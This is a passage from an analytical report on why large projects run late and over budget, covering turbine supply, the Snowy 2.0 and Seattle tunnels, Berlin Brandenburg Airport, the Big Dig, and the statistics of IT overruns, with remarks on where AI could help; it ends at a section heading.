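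More than half of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts were slot reservations rather than orders. GE Vernova (2026) told an investor conference that these customers have often paid 20 to 25 percent of the turbine's price before hiring a builder or securing fuel. Some turbines could therefore go to customers who aren't ready for them while customers who are ready wait. AI that tracked progress at every site could suggest which customers might swap delivery slots, but customers would have to admit that they were running late. Reservations add supply when the deposits pay for expansion, and GE Vernova says its customers' down payments are used this way.

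### Why manufacturers hesitate to expand

A manufacturer that builds a factory needs orders to continue for years after it opens. Around 2000, American power companies rushed to order gas turbines. Within a few years, buyers cancelled or postponed many orders, and manufacturers were left with capacity they could not use. Japan Steel Works took a similar risk with its new press. The Fukushima accident happened in the year the expansion was due to finish, and much of the expected demand never appeared.

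GE Vernova is now expanding inside its existing buildings, which limits how much it could lose. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, thinks the supply of large turbines will roughly match demand over the next five or six years. Siemens Energy is more optimistic about demand, and in June raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 gigawatts a year to 110–120, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

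Manufacturers also profit from the shortage. GE Vernova's prices for equipment ordered in the first half of 2026 were more than 20 percent higher than for orders in the last quarter of 2025. High prices give the company some reason not to expand too quickly, but they also attract competitors. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market.

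### What better thinking could change

Engineers can sometimes avoid the scarce part. Whitton notes that Canada, which had no heavy forging presses, designed reactors that didn't need heavy forgings. Manufacturers can also weld a large vessel together from smaller forgings, though inspectors then have more welds to check. Power companies waiting for large gas turbines can install smaller ones derived from aircraft engines. Strazik says these can be running about six months after delivery, while a large turbine may need another 18 months of work on site.

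GE Vernova has also built a prototype solid-state transformer, in which electronics do part of the work of an ordinary transformer's heavy core and windings. It plans to deliver the prototype to a data centre company by the end of 2026. AI could help engineers find more substitutes like these, but each new design needs its own tests and production line, so most would come too late for projects already in the queue.

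Getting more out of existing factories would help sooner. If better scheduling and fewer rejected castings cut the average production time by 10 percent at the factory running at 90 percent of capacity, its average delivery time would fall from ten months to less than five, because its spare capacity would almost double. The gain is smaller where a long backlog already exists. If GE Vernova made 22 gigawatts a year instead of 20, it would clear its 116-gigawatt backlog about six months sooner.

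GE Vernova expects to raise output by half without enlarging its factories, which suggests the factories have considerable room for improvement. But it needs hundreds of new machines and more castings and forgings from suppliers. It began hiring and training workers well over a year before its latest increase in output. Better coordination has helped with transformers. In the first half of 2026, the company took $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill.

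Better forecasts could encourage manufacturers to expand, or discourage them. Between the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and 2008, the world started fewer than four reactors a year. A forecaster who gave that record much weight would have doubted that the rate would soon exceed ten, and might have advised Japan Steel Works to build less. A manufacturer that remains unsure needs a customer who will pay even if the forecast is wrong.

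A manufacturer that decides to expand still has to build the factory. Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*, reports that Hitachi Energy planned to start building a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi in late 2026 and begin production in 2029. Better planning might bring that date forward, but the factory will need trained workers and equipment that has long lead times itself before it can ship a transformer.

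## Snowy 2.0 and the Seattle road tunnel: ground that was not as expected

Long stoppages at Snowy 2.0 in Australia and under central Seattle suggest that more thinking could prevent some of the delays caused by bad ground, but not all. Bad ground is a common example of a delay that no amount of thinking could prevent, because tunnel builders have to choose a route and buy a boring machine before they have seen most of the ground.

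### Snowy 2.0's cost and dates

Snowy 2.0 will join two reservoirs in New South Wales with 27 kilometres of tunnels and an underground power station. Pumps will push water uphill when electricity is plentiful, and the water will run back down through turbines when power is scarce. The government-owned company Snowy Hydro hired a joint venture called Future Generation as its main contractor.

The figures below are in Australian dollars and come from the Australian National Audit Office's *Delivery of Snowy 2.0* (2026), Xinhua's *Australia's largest renewable energy project to face 12-fold increase in cost* (2026) and Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Cost Reassessment Complete* (2026).

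| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, first announcement | A$2 billion | 2021 |
| December 2018, decision to build | A$6.1 billion | May 2026 |
| August 2023 | A$12 billion | December 2028 |
| October 2026 | A$22.2 billion, possibly A$25 billion | late 2029 |

The twelvefold increase in Xinhua's headline about Snowy 2.0 is measured from a figure the government gave before anyone had finished a feasibility study. Since the decision to build, the cost has risen 3.6 times, or 4.1 times if it reaches A$25 billion. The project is about three and a half years late.

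### Two stops in one tunnel

In March 2022 a boring machine named Florence began digging the 16-kilometre headrace tunnel, which will carry water from the upper reservoir. It soon got stuck in soft, wet ground, which crews had to reinforce before it could move again. In December a depression about nine metres deep opened above the machine. By then the machine had dug only about 150 metres and was about 30 metres below the surface, according to Water Power Magazine.

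ENR's *Sinking Ground Slows $5.4B Australia Tunnel Boring Project* reports that the machine had been running in open mode, with no pressurised fluid supporting the ground in front of the cutting head. That works in firm rock, but loose ground can flow into the machine and leave a hole above. Crews surveyed the area, injected grout and drilled ahead from the machine, according to Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Headrace Tunnel Update* (2022). They eventually switched the machine to slurry mode, which holds the ground back with a pressurised mixture of clay and water.

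The machine restarted on 8 December 2023, a year after it stopped. *Tunnels and Tunnelling* had reported around the end of August that crews had stabilised the ground and were waiting for regulatory approval. The wait for approval may therefore account for more than three months of the stop, though crews may have needed some of that time to prepare the machine.

In May 2024 the machine stopped again, this time because very hard rock was squeezing its shield. It had recently been advancing 12 metres a day. A project manager said the machine got stuck partly because it had turned too sharply into the hard rock, according to *Snowy 2.0 tunnel boring machine remains stuck after a month*. Crews cut the rock away with high-pressure water, and the machine restarted on 11 July.

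The two stops lasted about 14 months in total, so they can't explain the whole delay even if both were on the critical path. In July 2023 Snowy Hydro's project team told its board that the site had completed only 40 percent of the work planned for the previous year. The contractor's schedule did not assign workers and equipment to tasks, and the construction team reportedly did not trust it. Crews on one boring machine were losing 147 hours a month during shift changes, about a fifth of the total. Staggering the crews and making similar changes saved an estimated 320 days on that machine's work. The project's own estimate may be generous, but it suggests that better organisation could save almost as much time as the project had lost to the soft ground.

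The soft ground may not have been much of a surprise either. In *Snowy Hydro Corporate Plan update*, a 2023 release from Australia's energy department (DCCEEW), ministers said the builders should have expected it. The ministers were criticising a project they had inherited from their political opponents, but Snowy Hydro itself had said in October 2022 that the ground was highly variable "as anticipated", according to Tunnels and Tunnelling. If the company did expect such ground, its mistake was to start digging without being ready for it.

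### Seattle's buried pipe

Washington State's transport department built the State Route 99 tunnel to replace an elevated road that an earthquake had damaged in 2001. Its contractor, Seattle Tunnel Partners, used a boring machine 57.5 feet (17.5 metres) in diameter, then the largest in the world. The machine started digging in July 2013 and stopped that December after about 1,000 feet, roughly a tenth of the way.

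A few days before it stopped in December 2013, the Seattle tunneling machine hit an eight-inch steel pipe, left over from a well that the state's consultants had drilled in 2002 to study groundwater. The machine overheated, and inspectors found damage to the seals that protect its main bearing. Crews dug a pit 120 feet deep in front of the machine, lifted out its front end in March 2015, and replaced the bearing. Digging resumed in December 2015. The road opened in February 2019, about three years later than first planned.

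The contractor sought more than $300 million, arguing that the pipe was an obstacle the state had not properly disclosed. The state replied that the contract documents had shown the well, and it blamed the damage on the machine's design and the way the contractor ran it. In December 2019 a jury sided with the state and awarded it $57.2 million for the delay, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2022. The contractor's insurers also refused to pay. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court agreed that their policy excluded losses caused by defects in the machine's design, but it did not decide whether the design was defective.

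The verdict settled who should pay but didn't necessarily establish what broke the seals. Neither side's account implies that the ground was unknowable. If the pipe did the damage, someone could have found the well in the records and removed the pipe before the machine arrived. AI could find such wells cheaply by checking every old drilling record against the route. The other account is that the machine was badly designed or badly run. Once the seals had failed, faster thinking could have saved only part of the two years, because crews still had to dig the pit and take the machine apart.

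### How engineers investigate the ground

Engineers usually start with geological maps and then drill boreholes, bringing up narrow cores of rock or soil to test. When the decision to build was made, Snowy Hydro had drilled 38 boreholes for the underground works and was still drilling another ten, according to its *S10 Site and Ground Conditions* (2019). Hannam's *Catch-22* (2026) reports the contractors' statement that the initial survey of the longest tunnel had only 22 boreholes, with a gap of 1.75 kilometres between two of them. The contractors have an interest in making the owner's survey look thin, but a count of boreholes is easy to check.

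Boreholes sample very little of the ground. Suppose a tunnel is 16 kilometres long and 10 metres wide, and 22 vertical boreholes each produce a core six centimetres across. The cores contain about 0.6 cubic metres of the 1.26 million cubic metres of rock in the tunnel's path, or one part in two million.

Geologists interpolate between boreholes, assuming that the ground between two of them resembles what they found in each. This works well for thick, regular layers but badly for narrow bands of crushed rock. If a vertical band has width w and the boreholes are a distance s apart, the chance that one of them hits it is w/s. With 22 boreholes along 16 kilometres, s averages about 730 metres, so a band 100 metres wide has a 14 percent chance of being hit. Maps and geophysical surveys, which measure how the ground carries vibrations or electricity, make such bands easier to find, but their results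 are often ambiguous until someone drills.

Builders can also drill ahead from the boring machine to see what lies directly in the tunnel's path. The drilling reaches only a short distance, and the machine usually has to stop meanwhile. By then the builders have already chosen the route and the machine, so if they find bad ground, they may have time to inject grout but not to order different equipment.

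The most thorough way to investigate the ground is to dig a small tunnel first. Snowy Hydro's *S13 Early and Exploratory Works* (2019) describes an exploratory tunnel to the site of the underground power station, with horizontal drilling to measure the rock's condition, temperature and stress. That makes sense for one large cavern, but digging a second tunnel beside all 16 kilometres of the headrace would cost far more and could also run into bad ground.

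### Dividing the risk

A geotechnical baseline report describes the ground conditions that the owner and contractor agree to assume when they set the price. Suppose the baseline for a tunnel is 200 metres of soft ground. If the contractor meets 150 metres, it bears the cost, because the price already allowed for that much. If it meets 300 metres, it can claim for the extra 100. A more pessimistic baseline raises bids but reduces later claims.

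The consultancy SMEC wrote Snowy 2.0's baseline report and describes the division of risk as fair and balanced. The owner bore the risk of unknown ground, and the contractor the risk of working too slowly. But when a tunnelling machine slows down in bad rock, the two sides can easily disagree about whether the rock or the crew caused the delay.

By November 2022 the contractors had 47 open claims and had given notice of four more, seeking A$2.35 billion and 664 extra days. The claims concerned the project's design and poor coordination as well as geology. In June 2023 Snowy Hydro, the project's owner, thought the claims would probably cost it about A$1 billion if they went through the full process. It settled them that year and replaced the fixed-price contract with one that left it with most of the cost risk. A baseline report can prevent some disputes about money, but it doesn't make the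 ground easier to tunnel through.

### Whether more investigation reduces overruns

The best-known evidence is from the US National Research Council's *Geotechnical Site Investigations for Underground Projects* (1984), which examined 87 tunnel projects. It compared the length of borehole drilled per foot of tunnel with contractors' claims and with how far costs departed from the engineers' estimates. Projects with more drilling per foot generally came closer to their estimates. The council recommended drilling 1.5 feet of borehole per foot of tunnel and spending about 3 percent of the estimated project cost on investigation.

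By that standard, a 16-kilometre tunnel needs 24 kilometres of boreholes. To reach that total, Snowy 2.0's 22 boreholes would have had to average more than a kilometre deep, so the initial survey almost certainly fell far short. The standard is harder to meet under mountains, where each borehole must go deep to reach the tunnel.

A later British study by the engineering firms Mott MacDonald and Soil Mechanics, *Study of the Efficiency of Site Investigation Practices* (1994), found a similar pattern in highway contracts. The largest overruns were on projects that had spent little on investigation, although many others that spent little did well.

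Neither study was an experiment. Careful owners probably drill more and manage their contractors better, which would exaggerate the benefit of drilling. But owners also drill more where they expect bad ground, which would understate the benefit. And a borehole that finds bad rock may reduce the overrun only by raising the estimate, without making the tunnel open sooner.

### When another borehole is worth paying for

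Suppose a two-kilometre stretch of tunnel has a 20 percent chance of containing one band of soft ground 100 metres wide. If the machine hits the band without warning, it stops for a year at a cost of A$30 million a month, or A$360 million in total. The monthly figure is cautious, since Snowy 2.0 was spending A$100–150 million a month in mid-2023, though much of that paid for work elsewhere on the site. If engineers know about the band in advance, they can spend A$40 million on preparation and avoid the stop.

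If the band exists, each borehole has a 5 percent chance of hitting it, because the band takes up a twentieth of the stretch. One borehole is therefore worth p × q × (L − C), where p is the chance that the band exists, q is the chance of hitting it if it does, L is the cost of the stoppage and C is the cost of preparing. That is 0.2 × 0.05 × (A$360 million − A$40 million), or A$3.2 million. Twenty evenly spaced boreholes would be certain to find the band.

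| Plan | Drilling | Expected cost of preparing or stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boreholes | A$0 | A$72 million | A$72 million |
| 10 shallow boreholes at A$0.5 million each | A$5 million | A$40 million | A$45 million |
| 20 shallow boreholes at A$0.5 million each | A$10 million | A$8 million | A$18 million |
| 20 deep boreholes at A$4 million each | A$80 million | A$8 million | A$88 million |

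Where the tunnel is shallow, skipping the boreholes is a planning failure, because A$10 million of drilling avoids A$64 million of expected losses. Where it is deep, the same survey costs more than it saves, so a sensible planner accepts the risk and drills ahead from the machine. A stoppage there results from a lack of information, not poor planning. The example leaves out drilling time, which matters if construction has to wait, and assumes that engineers recognise the band and prepare properly.

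Snowy 2.0's first stoppage looks much more like the shallow case. The tunnel boring machine was about 30 metres down and 150 metres from its starting point, where boreholes should have been relatively cheap. Farther along the tunnel, finding a bad stretch of rock from the surface may be very expensive.

The owner may still decline to pay for worthwhile boreholes, because it has to buy them before the project is fully funded and bad news could stop the project. Outside checks may not help. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2022 that governance of Snowy 2.0's early stages was effective, but its audit did not cover the technical and feasibility assessments.

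### Predicting the ground with AI

Boring machines continuously record their thrust, torque and speed, and researchers have trained many models to infer ground conditions from these readings. High accuracy can be misleading. If the type of rock changes once every 100 metres, a program that predicts the same rock as in the previous metre is right 99 percent of the time and misses every change. It is also too easy a test to use randomly chosen metres from a tunnel the model was trained on, because they closely resemble neighbouring metres in the training data.

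Erharter and Marcher (2021) make a similar criticism in *On the pointlessness of machine learning based time delayed prediction of TBM operational data*. They examined models that forecast a tunnel boring machine's (TBM's) next readings from its earlier ones and found that the forecasts largely repeated the latest reading one step late. A better test would run the model on a tunnel that was not in its training data and count how many dangerous changes it predicted early enough for the crew to act.

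Better AI models might still help a project find more of the bad ground with the same 22 boreholes. They could combine old drilling records, surveys and machine readings, estimate where the ground is least certain, and recalculate the value of another borehole after each result. They could also warn operators sooner that a machine is overheating or turning too sharply. But where two kinds of rock fit the measurements equally well, someone still has to drill to find out which one is there.

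Even when bad ground is known in advance, getting through it can require a new machine. Snowy Hydro decided to use a fourth boring machine to cross the Long Plain Fault Zone, according to Water Power Magazine's *Snowy Hydro directs cost review as Snowy 2.0 remains on schedule*. With earlier planning, the company could have ordered that machine sooner, but it would still have had to pay for it and wait for it to dig.

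## Berlin Brandenburg Airport and the Big Dig: failures of design and coordination

Better thinking should have helped Berlin Brandenburg Airport and Boston's Big Dig more than most megaprojects. The faults that kept the airport closed were in a terminal its own planners had designed, whereas tunnel builders can't see most of the ground before they dig. The Big Dig, formally the Central Artery/Tunnel project, replaced an elevated motorway through the city centre with tunnels, but its designers also left out things they could have known about.

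### Berlin's terminal

The states of Berlin and Brandenburg own the airport with the German federal government, through a joint company that started building in September 2006.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | October 2011 | October 2020 |
| Months of construction | 61 | 169 |
| Cost | €2–2.8 billion, depending on what the budget covered | about €6 billion |

The company first moved the opening to June 2012, citing stricter EU security rules and the insolvency of an engineering firm. It then postponed again because of problems with the fire protection. According to a Bundestag paper, more postponements followed as other defects came to light, including escalators that were a few steps too short and an emergency power supply that did not work.

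The worst problem was the smoke extraction system, which has to clear enough smoke in a fire for people to find the exits. Detectors locate the fire, and a control system then opens some flaps, closes others and starts the right fans. The designers wanted a roof without chimneys, so in parts of the terminal the system had to pull smoke down into ducts, although hot smoke rises. It could do this only if the fans, cables and controls all worked together.

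The owners kept changing the terminal while crews were building it. They enlarged it, added shops and made room for the Airbus A380, a double-decker airliner. One such change can require many others. If a new row of shops divides a hall, smoke fills a different space and has to be vented by a different route, so engineers have to recalculate the airflow, move ducts, run new cables and rewrite the control program. In Berlin the drawings didn't keep up with construction. Crews overfilled cable trays and laid power and data cables together, where they could overheat or interfere with one another.

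The company had also left no single builder responsible for making the whole fire protection system work. In 2007 it received bids to build the whole terminal that were far above its budget, so it split the job into separate contracts and coordinated them itself.

The most detailed audit is *Betätigung des Landes Brandenburg als Gesellschafter der Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg GmbH* (2015), by the state's audit office, Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg. Its findings are provisional because the ministry responsible had not yet had a chance to reply. It reports that from 2010 to 2013 the company's outside auditors repeatedly pointed out that separate units with unconnected systems planned the airport's construction and operation. It also describes a dispute over who was responsible for fire protection in the airport's railway station.

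### The cancelled opening

By early 2012 the managers knew that the automatic controls would not be ready for June. They planned to station hundreds of people around the terminal to work the doors by hand if there was a fire, rather than postpone the opening. The local building authority would not accept this. The company cancelled the opening on 8 May, less than four weeks before it was due.

The Green group in Brandenburg's parliament (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) calls the cancellation a complete surprise. The company dismissed its general planner and technical managing director. The dismissals may have slowed the repairs, since the planners knew the drawings better than anyone.

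In February 2013, nine months after the opening was cancelled, the new technical director told the supervisory board that nobody had fully surveyed what crews had built. Engineers had been working from the documents they found, hoping to leave the building as it was, but the building differed considerably from those documents. Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg reports that he concluded the company could not reliably finish the design without a full survey and smoke tests.

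AI could have made that survey much faster, for example by comparing photographs and scans with the drawings. AI would have been far more useful before crews closed the ceilings, because afterwards someone had to open them to see the cables. Crews also had to replace wiring and retest the whole system. In May 2018 the terminal's safety technology was three months overdue, and another company's control system depended on it, according to Corporate Travel Community's *Was ist denn hier los* (2018).

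With a good simulation, the owners could also have seen how many months each change would add before they approved it. They might still have wanted the shops, but they could have chosen between a later opening and a smaller terminal.

The supervisory board might have asked harder questions if its members had known more about construction. In September 2012 Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, set up an inquiry at the request of the opposition parties. One of its questions was why the owners had appointed nobody with experience of comparable projects to the board. That question came from political opponents, so it is not a finding. However, the audit by Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg describes a case in which the owners had the facts and did not act on them. By November 2008 the company knew that protecting residents from noise would cost hundreds of millions of euros more than it had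 allowed for. Brandenburg's finance minister proposed setting money aside, but the audit reports that he could not get a majority in the board's finance committee.

The nine-year delay is hard to divide among changes to the brief, poor coordination and bad installation. Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg cites a review that criticised the project's own accountability report for gaps and errors and for not being organised by cause. But all three causes were failures of design, management or workmanship, so Berlin is good evidence that avoidable mistakes can cause most of a project's delay.

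### How much of the Big Dig's cost growth was error

The Big Dig's managers planned to finish in 1998 for $2.6 billion, in 1982 prices. By 2002 they expected to finish in 2005 for $14.6 billion. Howe's *Big Dig Cost Climbs to 24.3 Billion* puts the total with interest at $24.3 billion by about 2032.

The National Academies' *Completing the "Big Dig"* (2003) gives the managers' own breakdown of the $12 billion increase. The last row is the $12 billion minus the other three rows.

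| Part of the increase | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | $6.5 billion | 54% |
| Added scope, and measures to protect traffic and the environment | $3.4 billion | 28% |
| Efforts to keep to the schedule | $0.4 billion | 3% |
| Everything else, including errors | $1.8 billion | 15% |

Excluding inflation, the cost roughly tripled, from $2.6 billion to $8.1 billion. Delay caused some of the inflation, since work done later costs more. The second row also includes some bad estimating. The 1985 environmental study had already recognised that the project would need major measures to protect the city, but the estimate left out their cost. Managers have an obvious reason to describe such an omission as added scope.

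Changes to the Big Dig's construction contracts had cost about $1.6 billion by early 2003. Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff, the joint venture that managed the project for the state, attributed $263 million of this to design development and $357 million to site conditions that differed from the plans, and left $460 million unclassified. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Analysis of Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's Reply to The Boston Globe's Investigative News Series* (2003) instead counts more than $730 million of changes on contracts that began before the final design was approved, and more than $340 million on contracts with unexpected site conditions.

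Those contracts also changed for other reasons, so the Inspector General's figures probably overstate the cost of poor design, but they total only about 7 percent of $14.6 billion. Late drawings also added indirect costs by lengthening the project and exposing it to more inflation. Still, design errors alone clearly do not explain most of the increase.

### The forecast that officials had in 1994

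The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *A History of Central Artery/Tunnel Project Finances 1994* (2001) found that state officials had an accurate forecast years before they admitted to an overrun. In late 1994 Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff estimated the total at $13.8 billion, and Bechtel's president flew to Boston to make sure the governor heard the figure. At the time, officials were telling the public that the project would cost $8 billion.

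Officials closed the gap by changing assumptions. For contracts not yet signed, they cut every estimate by 13 percent, reduced the allowance for changes during construction from 26 to 7 percent, and dropped an 18 percent allowance for growth during design. If these adjustments compound, the expected cost of a contract with a basic estimate of $100 million falls from $149 million to $93 million. Officials also left out future inflation and the cost of managing the project after 2002.

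The joint venture's project manager favoured disclosure, and officials had him replaced. The state's transportation secretary wrote that the project needed someone with "a can-do attitude both publicly and privately." Local federal officials saw the assumptions in 1995 and reversed some of them, which raised the official figure to $10.4 billion. In December 1999 project officials considered disclosing an overrun of more than $1 billion before a bond sale, but did not do so and announced it two months later.

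The Inspector General wanted Washington to lift its cap on funding for the Big Dig, so he had a reason to emphasise what federal officials knew. But the 1994 forecast was within 3 percent of the official estimate in early 2001, and an AI could hardly have done better. Hiding that forecast looks like strategic misrepresentation, and the people responsible would have had the same reasons to hide an AI's forecast.

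### A missing arena and a crowded tunnel roof

Some of the Big Dig's design errors were simple. In October 1994, Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff completed preliminary drawings that showed clear ground for utility lines where the FleetCenter, a 19,600-seat arena, was being built. A newly hired engineer noticed the mistake in spring 1997, according to *Artery errors cost more than $1b* (Lewis and Murphy, 2003).

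The newspaper put the cost at nearly $1 million. Bechtel replies in *A Disservice to the Truth* that another firm's final drawings were at fault and that the rework cost $30,000. The Inspector General identifies a separate mistake next door, where designers overlooked rights the state had granted to the arena in 1993, and puts the redesign cost at nearly $2 million. Software that compared the drawings with a current map and the property records could have found both problems in minutes.

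*A Review of the Central Artery/Tunnel Project's Use of Anchor Bolts* (Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, 1998) describes a more revealing case, the ceiling of the Ted Williams Tunnel. Workers had to drill about 26,000 holes in the concrete roof for the bolts that would hold up the ceiling. The roof's designers knew that a ceiling would be added later but made no provision for attaching it, and they filled the concrete with a dense mesh of steel bars. Workers had instructions to find the bars by X-ray and drill between them, but neither X-rays nor any other method the contractor tried worked there, and half of the drilling attempts hit steel.

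The problem took 13 months and almost $800,000 to resolve, and the state finally let the contractor drill through the bars. In most of a later tunnel, builders cast steel channels into the roof to hold the ceiling. The builders here could have done the same if someone had thought about the ceiling in time. But one firm designed the roof and another designed the ceiling afterwards. Clash-checking software would have had no ceiling design to compare with the roof until Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff, which coordinated their work, asked for one early.

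The joint venture denied that checking final designs was its job. The Inspector General quotes a contract that required the joint venture to review those designs for coordination and accept or reject them. With responsibility in dispute, the state recovered only $30,000 in six years from changes worth about $83.5 million that it had identified for possible claims.

The Inspector General's staff also reviewed 13 contracts before construction started and warned the managers that contractors might be unable to get onto their sites on time. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *A Big Dig Cost Recovery Referral* (2003) found that delayed access and revised milestones then added $8.7 million to two of those contracts. The office was defending its own advice, but a good scheduling program could find conflicts of this kind.

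Finishing a design early has its own risks. Designers began work on one of the project's toll plazas six years before construction. After building started, the owner ordered more than $2 million of changes, mostly to keep up with newer technology. AI could help designers complete the drawings faster, which would let them start later.

### The 2006 ceiling collapse

On 10 July 2006, about 24 tonnes (26 US tons) of concrete and steel fell from the ceiling of a Big Dig tunnel onto a car and killed a passenger. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007) traces the accident to the glue that held the ceiling's steel anchors in the roof.

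This section was one of the few parts of the tunnel without cast-in channels, because crews had built it early to support a temporary ramp. The contractor glued threaded rods into drilled holes instead, using the faster-setting of two versions of the epoxy. It was strong enough to pass a short pull test but slowly deformed under a constant load (creep). In projections from tests after the accident, an anchor's movement increased 3.5 times after a month and 14 times after ten years.

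Several organisations had warnings long before the collapse.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | The fast-setting epoxy failed long-term load tests | Its supplier, Powers Fasteners, kept selling it without a clear warning |
| Autumn 1999 | The contractor found anchors slipping out of the roof | It replaced them with the same epoxy and pulled harder in the tests |
| December 1999 | The design firm, Gannett Fleming, received a draft report restricting the fast-setting version to short-term loads | It approved the anchors without asking which version the contractor was using |
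| December 2001 | An inspector found slipping anchors that had passed the harder test | The contractor replaced and retested them |
| 2003–06 | The tunnel's owner had an inspection manual | It did not inspect the tunnel |

Some people did see the problem. In December 1999 an engineer at Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff wrote that an explanation of why the anchors had failed was "glaringly absent" from the contractor's proposal. But the managers suspected that the contractor had installed the anchors carelessly, and the two sides spent weeks arguing over who should pay for new tests. The managers closed the case in January 2001.

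The investigators also found that almost nobody on the project understood creep, which makes the collapse unusually strong evidence for the value of better thinking. Someone had already run the necessary test, and by the end of 1999 the project's own files contained both the restriction and invoices for the fast-setting epoxy. An AI that read those files could have connected the two three years before the tunnel opened. The managers would then have had to pay for new anchors, an expense that is harder to defer when the danger is in writing.

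The collapse came after the tunnel opened, so it is weak evidence about the speed of construction. It did finally lead Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff and other contractors to agree, in January 2008, to a $458.2 million settlement covering the collapse, leaks and design errors, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Total Big Dig Recoveries to Date*.

### Digital building models

A digital building model is a three-dimensional model that also records what each pipe, beam and cable tray is made of and sometimes when crews will install it. Software can search the model for clashes, such as a pipe that runs through a beam. Such a search could have found the clash with the arena if someone had put the arena in the model, and the clashes in the tunnel roof if someone had modelled the ceiling anchors and every steel bar. It would not have found the problem with the epoxy, because the epoxy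 fitted its holes. In Berlin, the model would have helped only while it matched the building.

The most often quoted evidence is a 2007 Stanford University review of 32 projects that used such models. It reported that finding clashes saved up to 10 percent of the contract value, and that project time fell by up to 7 percent. These figures are the best results rather than averages, and the review did not compare the projects with similar ones built without models. Companies that adopted the technology early may also have been better managed.

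The Big Dig suggests that 10 percent is generous. Its construction was worth about $9 billion, so a 10 percent saving would have been $900 million. That is more than three times what the managers attributed to design development, and more than the Inspector General's figure for contracts begun before final design. Seven percent of Berlin's planned schedule would have been about four months. A model might have saved far more than that in Berlin, because the airport's problems were much worse than usual, but a review of ordinary projects can't show how much.

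Counting clashes can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose software finds 2,000 clashes and a consultant values each at $1,500, or $3 million in total. If one misplaced pipe causes 500 of them and crews would have fixed another 1,000 in a few minutes each, the saving is closer to $750,000. A better study would compare the hours crews spent on rework across similar buildings by the same company, some with models and some without.

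People also have to use the model. Vogtle had one, and its crews still ran conduit where a pipe was due to go.

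## Government software projects: overruns where almost all the work is thinking

Software needs no concrete, forgings or tunnels, and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. If physical limits caused most overruns, software projects should run close to plan. The typical project keeps to its budget, but a minority go over by several times the original estimate, and some of the worst failures are public projects that employed thousands of capable people.

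### The typical overrun and the extreme ones

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, 92 percent of them at public agencies. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covered 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had usable cost figures.

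| | 2011 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual cost | $167 million | $14.7 million |
| Median overrun | not given | 0% |
| Mean overrun | 27% | 80% |
| Extreme projects | one in six, averaging 200% over budget | 495 projects (11%) that cost more than double the estimate |

In the 2011 sample, the extreme projects account for more than the entire average overrun. One project in six at 200 percent over budget would alone produce a mean overrun of 33 percent, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average.

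Software overruns are the worst of any project type by some measures but not others. The median software project keeps to its budget, unlike the median railway. Software's mean overrun is high, but well below nuclear power's in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's ranking. In the same ranking, 18 percent of IT projects went more than 50 percent over budget, and those projects averaged 447 percent over, the highest such average for any project type.

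Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. According to *Overspend?* (2013), the typical public-sector IT project finished 24 percent late. The 18 percent that spun out of control typically cost 130 percent more than planned but finished only 41 percent late. By comparison, the Flamanville 3 reactor took four times as long as planned. Software managers may stay closer to schedule because, unlike reactor builders, they can drop features or launch an unfinished system.

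### Why the mean is unstable

The largest overrun in the 2022 data was on a job that a company budgeted at $1,500 and that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. The mean overrun across all 4,677 projects is 80 percent. It falls to about 74 percent without that job, and to about 69 percent without the worst public project as well.

A mean this sensitive is a sign of a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the share costing more than x times the estimate is roughly (x/2)^(−1.3). Each time x doubles, the share falls to about 41 percent of its previous value. Under this formula, about 200 of the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate would cost more than four times the estimate, and about 80 would cost more than eight times.

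The 41 percent matters because projects in each band overspend by about twice as much as those in the band before. The mean settles down as researchers collect more projects if fewer than half of those in each band reach the next. If more than half do, each band adds more to the total overspend than the previous one, and the mean keeps growing with the sample. The researchers found this second pattern when they looked only at projects above a cut-off of between 7 and 19 times the estimate, and they concluded that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist.

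That conclusion is too strong. It rests on roughly a hundred projects, and the fitted tail has a mean when the cut-off is outside that range. Real owners also run out of money or cancel projects. But the practical warning is sound: a manager who has seen fifty ordinary projects has learned very little about the worst case.

### Weaknesses of the data

The median estimate in the 2022 study was $0.7 million, so the typical project was closer in scale to a website than to a national health record system. The researchers split the sample into thirds by size and found similar tails in each, but even in the top third, most projects were far below a billion dollars.

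Only 29 of the 367 companies approached for the study agreed to share data, and those 29 kept careful records. The study also leaves out cancelled projects. Both omissions probably make software projects look better than they are. The paper reports that 26.5 percent of projects are in the tail, presumably meaning 26.5 percent of those that overran, since the 495 projects in the tail are only 11 percent of all 4,677.

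The researchers' explanation for the tail, that overruns spread between linked components, is plausible but untested. They simulated a system of 300 components in which about half depended on nothing and one was linked to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component linked to it, and so on down the chain. The results resembled a power law. However, the simulation assumes that overruns don't shrink as they spread, and its power law begins only at about 29 times the planned cost, a level far above that of almost every real project.

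### The National Programme for IT

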